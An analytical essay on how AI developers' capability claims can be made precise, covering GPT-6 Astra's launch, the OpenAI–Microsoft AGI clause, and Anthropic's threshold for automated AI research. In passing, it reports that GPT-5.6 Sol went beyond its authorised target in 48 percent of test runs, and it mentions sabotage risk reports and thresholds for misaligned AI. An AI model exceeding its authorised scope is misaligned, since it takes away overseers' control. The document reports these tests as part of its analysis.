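# Making AI developers' capability claims precise enough to be held to account

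## What a capability claim is and what makes one checkable

A capability claim is a statement that a named AI system can, cannot or will be able to do something. AI developers make such claims when they launch models, sign contracts, report on safety tests and raise money. Investors pay for abilities that a company says its systems have or will soon have. Several developers have promised to add safeguards, or to halt work, once a model reaches a stated level of ability, and lawmakers in California and the European Union have begun to attach legal duties to those promises. But developers word many of their claims so loosely that no test result could contradict them.

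In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model that writes software, operates other programs and works on scientific problems. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" ("aligned" means, roughly, that the model does what people intend). A narrower claim comes from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on puzzle games that come without instructions. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7 percent on the Semi-Private games of the ARC-AGI-3 test, at its highest reasoning setting and with the standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000. The harness is the software that connects a model to the games and carries its notes forward.

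Nobody can show the superlative to be false, because OpenAI did not say how it ranks intelligence. The same announcement has a table in which Astra scores 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and three Anthropic models score higher, up to 65.7, but OpenAI could reply that it had other measures in mind. ARC Prize could not make that reply about the score it reported. If it, or anyone it admits to the games, repeated the run and got 40 percent, somebody would have to explain the difference. The stated conditions matter as much as the number. Astra's best score rose to 99.9 percent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks, and OpenAI gave that figure in its announcement.

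### The parts of a checkable claim

Operationalizing a broad term means replacing it with a test and a pass mark that different people would apply in the same way. For a capability claim, this means specifying seven parts.

| Part | What a reader needs to know | The superlative | The test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and version | Which model, in which release and setting | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra, "max" reasoning |
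| Task | What the system has to do | Not stated | Solve the Semi-Private games of ARC-AGI-3 |
| Pass mark | How well it has to do it | "Most", on no stated scale | A percentage, with a human baseline for comparison |
| Elicitation | With what tools, prompts, budget and attempts | Not stated | Standard harness, about $26,000 |
| Effective date | As of when the claim is true | Launch, September 2026 | Launch, September 2026 |
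| Who decides | Whose verdict counts | Nobody named | The testing organisation, under a published policy |
| What follows if it is false | Who must then do what | Not stated | Not stated |

A claim should state the version because one name often covers several products. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, differs slightly between ChatGPT's chat mode and the interface for programmers. Ten governments and government bodies that cooperate on AI testing similarly warn that different providers may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, in *Best Practice* (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

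Elicitation is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. It can change a result more than switching models does. On the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5 percent at low reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at the maximum. On a test of reverse-engineering software, it solved 88.0 percent of tasks in one attempt and 99.2 percent within four. Too little elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is. Testers can also make a model look stronger than it is if they tune their prompts on the same questions whose results they report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore suggests holding back about 20 to 30 percent of the questions until the tuning is over.

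Papers that evaluate language models often omit the date of the test. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined some 18,500 such papers and found that only 18.4 percent of those available in full text gave the date. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one publicly available at the time, on an index where Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The researchers had to estimate the test date for many papers. Among the 746 that stated it and tested a model with an index score, the gap was 3.52 points, so the size of the lag is less certain than its direction.

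A pass mark is most convincing when the tester sets it before seeing the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state which scores would count for or against a dangerous ability, and whether they chose those scores in advance. Applying a pass mark also turns a measurement into a judgement. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, call a bare score descriptive and a conclusion such as "safe enough to release" normative. They argue that outsiders can usually check the score more easily than the conclusion, although the conclusion matters far more.

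At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave an extreme answer to the question of who decides whether a capability claim is true. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached artificial general intelligence, and leaves users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. If each user decides separately, the question will never be settled.

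The last part involves two questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what observation would make the developer withdraw the claim. McCaslin and colleagues ask for this under the name "falsification conditions". The second is what the developer would then owe and to whom, such as a correction, a delayed release, or a payment. A scientific reporting standard can cover only the first question.

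Developers' safety reports have left out many of these parts. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the criteria from *STREAM*'s scoring scheme to several reports from that year. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one biology test and 8 of 22 for another. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19 for any test. These counts measure only disclosure, so a poorly reported test may still have been a good one.

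### Present, absent or coming

One sound demonstration is enough to support a claim that a model can do something. OpenAI reports that in expert-led assessments Astra, running without its production safeguards, used previously unknown vulnerabilities to run arbitrary code in hardened web browsers. If the report is accurate, Astra has this ability even if it fails elsewhere, though how reliably it succeeds remains an open question.

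Claims that a model lacks an ability are harder to support, since a failure may reflect a poor prompt or a small budget. The best support is failure on a test so easy that a model with the ability should pass it. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which human novices score 60 percent. A model that scores below 60 percent very probably lacks expert-level skill, because answering such questions is much easier than helping in a real laboratory. A higher score is only minor evidence of the skill, so the model would need further testing.

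Many statements that a model lacks a capability also generalize from one model to all models. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts they audited drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. A finding that one small model failed at diagnosis with no tools and its reasoning switched off can become the headline that AI fails at diagnosis. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the tests, so they cannot say how many of these conclusions a better model would overturn.

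Two kinds of statement can be mistaken for claims that a model lacks a capability. The first describes how a model behaved. OpenAI reports that in a test built around a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent of the time. Astra may still be able to do so, even though it did not in that test. The second is an admission of ignorance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The developers did not claim that the models had this capability or that they lacked it.

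Claims about future abilities need a date above all. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* describes the company's previous model as an early glimpse of "how AI will soon contribute to scientific progress". The forecast has no deadline, so it can never fail, and "contribute" is weak enough that some readers will think it had already come true. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting checklist, would have evaluators state any forecast's assumptions, its margin of uncertainty and the conditions that would falsify it.

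### AGI, benchmarks and safety frameworks

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the broadest capability claim in use. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues define it as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. This definition doesn't specify which tasks can be left out or which humans the system is compared with. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that performs a thousand trades well but learns a new one slowly might meet the first definition but not the second. OpenAI has used definitions of its own, including in its dealings with Microsoft. With several definitions in use, Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" while ARC Prize, which had just recorded Astra's near-perfect score, wrote that it was not claiming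 the model was AGI. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the term "operationally unstable" and avoid it.

A benchmark is a standardised test, usually with a numerical score, for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. It supplies the task and the scale that a word like "intelligent" lacks. A benchmark becomes "saturated" when many models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes them. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. ARC Prize concedes that this is true of its own games, which have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much real work.

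A safety framework is a developer's published policy for handling severe risks from its most advanced models. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Most of these policies consist of if-then commitments. For instance, if tests show that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer will tighten security, restrict access and monitor use in real time. The "if" half is a capability threshold. According to Bengio and colleagues, xAI and Magic tie thresholds to benchmark scores, while other companies describe levels of danger in words. Few set explicit numerical limits on risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

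### What developers tell investors, customers and regulators

A developer seeking money may gain by claiming more. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) describes how private funding rewards researchers and developers who exaggerate the speed and novelty of their work and play down safety concerns. Checking then falls to consumers, regulators and outside researchers, who often have no access to the systems. The sums have since grown. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June 2026, about a week after a funding round that reportedly valued it at $965 billion, and OpenAI followed on 8 June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. A commentary in Fortune (2026) warns that investors in AI companies risk paying high prices for abilities that are still experimental or limited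 in scope. Customers face a milder version of the problem. TechSpot's *Apple, Google, Microsoft, and Samsung revise advertising over exaggerated AI claims* reports that a US advertising industry watchdog has reviewed AI marketing and found both supported and unsupported claims.

With regulators, developers can have the opposite incentive, to understate a model's ability, because a finding of high ability may delay its release. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after determining that the model's hacking skills could reach "Critical", the top level in its safety framework. A company that expects such delays has a reason to test less thoroughly or to interpret an ambiguous result as low ability, though this doesn't prove that any company has done so. OpenAI did announce that Astra had met the threshold, on the same page where it advertised a perfect score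 on a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, so a dangerous capability can also be a selling point.

Developers often have different incentives with different audiences, so comparing what they tell each one is a way to test their claims. If a company tells investors that its models do most of its research, and in the same month tells a regulator that they cannot do a researcher's job, it owes at least one of them an explanation. The comparison is fair only when both claims refer to the same model version, date and elicitation method. Astra can write working exploits without safeguards, but the version on sale refuses to, so "it can" and "it will not" may both be honest. A company can also tell every audience the same wrong thing, so consistency doesn't show that a claim is true.

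### Who can demand precision

A contract is the most direct way to hold a developer to a capability claim. The parties can define the capability, name who decides whether the definition has been met, and attach a payment or a loss of rights to the outcome. Each can take the other to court or arbitration. Outsiders usually have no standing to enforce the contract and may never see it.

In a voluntary framework, the developer sets the threshold, runs the tests, announces the result and may revise the policy afterwards. Others can criticise the developer, and customers or staff can leave. Bengio and colleagues note that external checks on compliance remain limited, that no standardised audits exist, and that a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies kept them unevenly.

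The law lets public authorities hold developers to account, and shareholders can sue over claims made to investors. The EU's AI Act sets safety and transparency duties for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged it too soon to assess the effects of such laws. Legislatures and contracting parties still have few accepted testing methods to cite. NIST, the US standards agency, began consulting on draft voluntary guidance in January 2026, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

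Each of these instruments needs precise claims, because nobody can enforce a vague one. Bloomberg Government's *Overpromising Gen AI's Abilities Creates a Pitfall for Companies* reports that a US federal court held that calling an AI model a "fairly magical thing" was too loose to verify. But people can game a precise claim by meeting or avoiding the letter of a definition while defeating its purpose. For example, if a duty begins at a fixed amount of training computation, a developer can build a dangerous model just below it. Lawyers know this as the choice between rules, which fix in advance what counts, and standards, which leave the judgement for later. Tighter wording settles what a claim means, but people then argue over whether the test still measures what its drafters cared about.

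## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

From 2019, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its biggest investor, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on a capability claim. The contract gave Microsoft a licence to OpenAI's technology but excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI). If OpenAI reached AGI, Microsoft could lose the most valuable product of the research it was paying for. The companies kept some version of this clause for almost seven years, during which they changed what counted as AGI, who decided whether OpenAI had reached it, and what would follow. They published only part of the terms.

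| Terms | What counted as AGI | Who decided | What would follow | How outsiders know the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | A highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's board | Microsoft has no licence to the AGI system | Court exhibit |
| 2023 | Systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits | OpenAI, though Microsoft could sue | Microsoft's access ends or narrows | Press reports only |
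| October 2025 | Unpublished | OpenAI declares AGI, an expert panel verifies it | Revenue share, exclusivity and research rights end | They don't |
| April 2026 | No definition needed for payments | Nobody | Payments run to 2030 and the licence to 2032 regardless | Not applicable |

### "Pre-AGI" technology

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) said it needed capital for computing power and would rather license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" than become a product company. Microsoft became its preferred partner for selling those technologies and its exclusive cloud provider. The announcement did not specify where "pre-AGI" ended, but it described AGI as a system that can master a field of study as well as a world expert, and master more fields than any one person.

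OpenAI already had a different definition in its Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The two definitions can give different answers. A system might master twenty academic fields but be unable to do most paid work, including nursing, cooking and driving. Another might outperform the average worker at most jobs without reaching world-expert level in any field. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), sets the successive wordings side by side.

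For years outsiders could not tell which definition the contract used. The 2019 contract then became a public exhibit at the trial in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission. *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, techyes' copy of a post from the news site The Verge, reports that the 36-page contract uses the Charter's definition almost word for word.

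That wording names a task and a comparison, which is more than "most intelligent model" does, but it leaves out nearly everything else a tester would need. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours worked or wages paid. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best in each trade. If physical labour counts as work, a system that only runs on computers may never qualify. The contract also has "a system" where the Charter has "systems", so OpenAI and Microsoft could have disagreed about whether a family of specialised models could qualify together.

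OpenAI's board had the power to decide these questions. A page on OpenAI's website, quoted in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*, said that the board determines when the company has attained AGI, and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms exclude such a system. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but it could veto other matters because it had supplied 85 percent of the limited partners' money. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the Musk case, lists changes to OpenAI's structure, payouts to partners and mergers among the decisions that needed Microsoft's approval, but does not list a declaration of AGI.

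OpenAI got money and computing power while keeping AGI, its biggest prospective invention, out of Microsoft's hands. Microsoft got a customer for its cloud service, Azure, and a commercial licence, but risked OpenAI one day declaring the licence exhausted. Accounts give different reasons why Microsoft's executives accepted this risk. The Information reports that they had few reservations at the time, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. The Wall Street Journal's sources, as relayed by Futurism, recall that some executives thought the clause "arbitrary and unenforceable" but that Microsoft was too far behind in AI to refuse it. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote in an email that he had become "very, very worried" about Google's lead, which partly supports the second account. In either case, the vague trigger mattered little to Microsoft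 in 2019, because nobody expected to need it soon.

### The $100 billion test

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023, and that year the companies reached a new agreement. Its AGI terms are publicly known only from press reports. In December 2024 The Information, citing documents that OpenAI had given to investors, reported that under the agreement OpenAI would have achieved AGI only once it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled (quoted in Willison). The documents put those profits at about $100 billion.

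OpenAI had capped its investors' returns in 2019. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, doubted that such a cap would constrain anybody, and noted in an email that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports from the trial that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 nevertheless set a target return of $92 billion on investments of about $13 billion, roughly seven times the money.

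The profit test makes commercial sense for Microsoft because it meant OpenAI could not shut Microsoft out before it had technology good enough to pay Microsoft back. But it is a poor definition of general intelligence, since a narrow product could pass by selling extremely well, and a system that outperformed every human worker could fail if competition drove its price down to cost.

Press accounts also disagree on whether the profit test replaced the Charter's definition. According to The Information, OpenAI would reach AGI "only when" its systems met the test. The Wall Street Journal's sources described a separate category called "sufficient AGI", which OpenAI could "also" declare based on profits. If those sources were right, the contract had two triggers, and the board could still have tried to declare AGI under the Charter's definition.

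That possibility mattered to Microsoft because OpenAI's board had shown that it would act alone. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft learned of it 10 to 15 minutes before he did. Altman returned within days, after Microsoft executives, including chief executive Satya Nadella, gave their opinions of candidates for a new board. GeekWire calls Microsoft's role "something closer to a shadow veto". By the end of that month neither company could present the board as a neutral judge of whether AGI had arrived.

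The Journal's unnamed sources also said that OpenAI executives had discussed declaring AGI on the basis of a coding agent that was better than an advanced human programmer. This would have been a weak case under the Charter's wording, because programming is only one occupation. Microsoft could have sued, but the lawsuit might have lasted years, and OpenAI could have used the threat of a declaration in negotiations in the meantime. OpenAI made no such declaration.

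### The expert panel

In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) still described its rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue as fixed through 2030. But OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a more conventional company and needed Microsoft's consent. The negotiations took most of a year, and Fortune describes them as a source of tension. Under the agreement announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft received a stake of about 27 percent, worth some $135 billion, and OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had achieved AGI. An "independent expert panel" would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025).

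Under the agreement, Microsoft's rights would no longer all end at once. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, subject to safety conditions. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop its systems, until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's exclusive licence, and Azure's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to programmers, would also last until AGI.

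OpenAI therefore still had reasons to declare AGI early, since verification would end the revenue share and let it sell through other clouds. Microsoft had reasons to hope the panel would reject the claim. But a wrong or disputed verdict could now do less damage, because Microsoft would have the AGI system until 2032 whatever the panel decided. It had stood to lose that system under the 2019 terms.

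The same document shows that the two companies could write more exact triggers. Several rights ended on a set date. Microsoft gained permission to pursue AGI by itself or with others, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to thresholds of computing power, which engineers can measure. OpenAI described those thresholds as far above the systems used to train the leading models of the day. For AGI itself, the companies specified who would decide whether it had been reached but published no test for deciding.

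The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* criticised the arrangement because OpenAI and Microsoft had given no definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no names of its members, and because the companies with the most money at stake would run the process. Both chief executives had also belittled the concept. Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" in August 2025, and Nadella had said earlier that year that claiming an AGI milestone for oneself was "nonsensical benchmark hacking". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI*, the two men had no common definition or timeline in a joint podcast after the deal.

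The Decoder also pointed to a March 2025 blog post in which OpenAI stopped treating AGI as a single moment and called the first AGI "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". A contract can still set a threshold on a continuous scale, as speed limits and pension ages do, but it needs a number, and if this contract had one, outsiders could not see it. Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also left a newer goal without a criterion for success. They forecast a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and said they would define what that meant when they got there.

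Part of the criticism goes too far in inferring that the panel had no criteria because the companies published none. A later joint statement refers to a "contractual definition of AGI" as something that existed. There are also good reasons to let two large companies define a term in private. Each had lawyers, knew the technology, and would bear the losses from its own mistakes. They needed a definition for dividing money and rights, and a profit figure may serve that purpose better than a scientifically correct account of intelligence. They could also renegotiate when the wording stopped suiting them, and they did so repeatedly. Secrecy can also reduce gaming, since a developer's engineers can't tune a model to criteria they haven't seen, although here the developer was one of the two companies that knew the criteria.

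This defence is weaker when other people are affected. OpenAI had presented the exclusion of AGI as part of the structure that kept it faithful to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. By that account, the clause protected the public as well as OpenAI's finances, and postponing recognition of AGI until investors could collect $100 billion would postpone that protection too. Microsoft's shareholders also had an interest. The company's share price rose about 2 percent on the news of the October agreement, and people who bought shares that day could not read the definition of AGI on which part of its revenue depended.

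The Musk trial involved little discussion of the term "AGI", though it might have forced a public one. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the jury that this was not "a technical case" but one about broken promises, The Information reports, and barred both sides from going into detail on AGI's risks.

### Amazon's $35 billion and the end of the clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion, of which Amazon had agreed to supply up to $50 billion. The same day OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft issued a joint statement saying that the round did not change their own arrangement. It said that the definition of AGI in their contract, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The statement did not give the definition, so readers still could not tell whether it was the Charter's wording, the profit test or something newer.

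Two days earlier, The Information had reported that Amazon was negotiating to invest $15 billion in OpenAI immediately and another $35 billion if OpenAI either reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The Standard's *Amazon's US$50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* notes that Reuters could not verify the report.

Amazon's filings with the US securities regulator confirm half of the report. GeekWire found that Amazon may buy the remaining shares at any time, and must buy them if OpenAI lists its shares or a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurs. Amazon would have five business days to buy after a Mandatory Funding Event, but it blacked out the definition of that term in the public version. The obligation expires at the end of 2028.

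GeekWire takes a remark by Altman as a sign that the redacted milestone is not AGI. "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached," Altman told CNBC. That would rule out a clause like Microsoft's, under which rights end at AGI, but not one under which AGI triggers a payment. So the listing condition is established, but the AGI condition is still known only from a report about a draft. OpenAI's planned listing may bring in the $35 billion before anyone has to apply the redacted milestone.

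Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their own trigger two months later. OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement on 27 April, under which OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The percentage is the same as before, but total payments are capped. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, though other companies may now obtain one too. Microsoft stops paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and OpenAI may sell all its products through any cloud provider.

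OpenAI could no longer end its payments early by reaching AGI, and Microsoft could no longer hope to keep its exclusive rights for as long as AGI had not been reached. In return, OpenAI got a cap on what it owed, and Microsoft got payments that no expert panel could stop. The announcement does not mention AGI or the panel. Willison took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the clause had ended, "as far as I can tell", and The Verge concluded the same. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in September that it had ended.

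### Applying the definitions to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes these quotations from The New Stack, a technology news site. Brockman and Altman, who had dismissed the term a year earlier, both suggested that people might look back on the launch as the moment AGI arrived. Siegler, a technology columnist, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

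Suppose that the old definitions had still been in force that day, and that Microsoft had asked whether Astra met them.

Whether Astra meets the Charter's definition depends on what counts as work. If the definition covers all paid work, including manual work, Astra fails because it is software. If it covers only work done at a computer, someone would have to give Astra a broad sample of such jobs, with little supervision, and count how often it did better than human workers. OpenAI's launch results don't include such a comparison. A near-perfect score on ARC Prize's puzzle games shows that a model can work out unfamiliar rules, which is not by itself something employers pay for. Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI's board could have decided either way, and a court would have had little basis in the text for rejecting its decision.

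The profit test has at least two readings. If it requires profits already earned, Astra clearly fails, because OpenAI was still losing money in 2026 and had never come near $100 billion in profit. But the reported wording requires the *ability* to generate profits, and a company that is losing money may still have that ability. For example, it may sell its current models for more than they cost to run, but spend more than that surplus on training the next ones.

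To apply the second reading, the companies would have had to agree on a period. With invented earnings of $10 billion a year after running costs, Astra would reach the required $100 billion if the contract allowed ten years, but not if it allowed five. If newer models replaced it after a year, as happens in this industry, it would have earned a tenth of that sum. The companies would also have had to agree on which costs to deduct. Astra was OpenAI's largest training run, using more than 100,000 specialised chips (GPUs), and an accountant could charge the cost of training to Astra or treat it as research that will also benefit later models.

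OpenAI could have argued that the answer was yes. The investors in the February round valued the company at $730 billion before their investment, and few would have paid that price for a business they expected to earn less than $100 billion over its lifetime. Microsoft could have replied that those investors were paying for models that did not yet exist. Both arguments are reasonable, and the reported wording is consistent with either.

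The October 2025 procedure gives no answer, because the panel's role was to verify a declaration by OpenAI and Brockman did not make one. If OpenAI had declared AGI, the verdict would have depended on unnamed experts and unpublished criteria, and it would have determined whether OpenAI kept sharing its revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's lawyers would therefore have had good reason to ask whether "welcome to the AGI era", said by OpenAI's president at a press briefing, was a declaration, but by September 2026 no payment depended on the answer.

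## Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the definition of one of its most important capability thresholds and logged each revision, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft kept their working definition of AGI largely private. The threshold concerns AI systems that take over AI research or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) warns that such systems could cause "extreme acceleration in AI progress", which would lead to many other dangers, including humanity losing control over civilisation.

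The threshold is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary safety framework that Anthropic first published in September 2023. Anthropic meets its legal duties to publish a framework through separate documents. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that no company had published such a policy before. Anthropic added the automated research threshold in October 2024 and has reworded it four times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

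| Version | What counted | How Anthropic was to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | No research threshold; the nearest one covered models that can copy themselves and adapt without human help | Tests fixed in advance, with a sixfold buffer |
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development | A case that models are far enough from the threshold |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two levels: fully automating entry-level AI research, and dramatically accelerating progress | The same |
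| 3.0, February 2026 | Fully automating or dramatically accelerating the work of large, top-tier research teams | An argument in a regular Risk Report |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same, but "doubling" means the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity | The same |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, but AI that merely offsets a slowdown does not count | The same |

### Fixed tests and the sixfold buffer

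The 2023 policy relied mostly on rules. Anthropic's board approved the tests in advance, and a model that reached the autonomy threshold would automatically need stricter safeguards. Testers had to use 1 percent of computing power on elicitation, repeat the tests at least every three months, and leave a buffer so that the tests would catch a model while it was still a sixfold scale-up short of the threshold.

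A year later Anthropic checked its own compliance and listed its failures on its policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain the testers had not designed their tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because nobody could predict such a margin with confidence. Anthropic judged that these failures posed minimal risk.

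The fixed rules made Anthropic easier to hold to account, because outsiders can see a three-day delay only if the policy sets a deadline. But the buffer was a precise number, with no method for measuring it.

Version 2.0 dropped the prescribed tests, the 1 percent and the buffer, and lengthened the interval to six months. Anthropic instead had to make an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. The new version was stricter in one respect, because Anthropic had to argue that a model was safe even if no test had been triggered. It was also much harder to enforce, because careful people can disagree about what counts as "sufficiently far."

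In March 2025 Anthropic split the research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic would then have to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend, and explain how it had dealt with them. A model would reach the higher level if it could dramatically speed up the rate at which models improve.

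### The rewrite of 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the lower level, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced both levels with a single threshold, which a model would meet by automating or dramatically accelerating the work of "large, top-tier teams". Anthropic had moved the threshold from the work of a junior employee to that of a research department just as its models were approaching the lower level. The timing looks bad, but Anthropic kept much of what the lower level had required. Version 3.0 has a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and Anthropic assesses that risk in every Risk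 Report.

The new wording in version 3.0 referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to either AI progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic said that it meant AI progress.

The July revision addressed a harder case. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its old speed because good ideas were running out, but AI tools kept it going at the old speed. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, yet nobody would see any acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, which is meant to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which each generation of AI speeds up the next. Anthropic acknowledges in the changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

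Under version 3.4, Anthropic considers the threshold met if it determines that either of these conditions holds:

- **Replacement.** Its models could fully substitute for all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- **Acceleration.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities overall to improve at double the normal rate. The new rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also double the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations. Automated research or engineering must plausibly explain much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more compute or general productivity gains. The trend must also look likely to lead to still faster progress if it continues.

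This threshold is far more exact than "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", because it includes numbers, a baseline and a cause. Anthropic only requires the cause to be plausible, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the policy doesn't specify which measure of overall capabilities to use or how long the doubling must last.

### What doubling means

Anthropic explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much compute and make their algorithms 3 times as efficient, which gives a 9-fold "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate means making two normal years of progress in one. Because the gains multiply, the effective scaleup for that year is 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

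The example shows how demanding the test is. If compute still grows only 3-fold a year, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar figure and estimates how much faster researchers would have to work. Algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If both matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires researchers to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and calls the estimate very uncertain.

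In the same model, doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by about 40 percent and, in Anthropic's example, overall progress by about 20 percent. Without the April clarification, someone who read version 3.0 as referring to productivity would therefore have declared the threshold met much earlier than someone who read it as referring to AI progress.

The missing time period matters just as much. Cotra discusses one measure of Anthropic's overall progress, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Suppose the best score on such an index had been rising by 14 points a year, so double the rate would be 28. A new model then beats the old record by five points after 67 days, which is a rate of about 27 points a year, just short of double.

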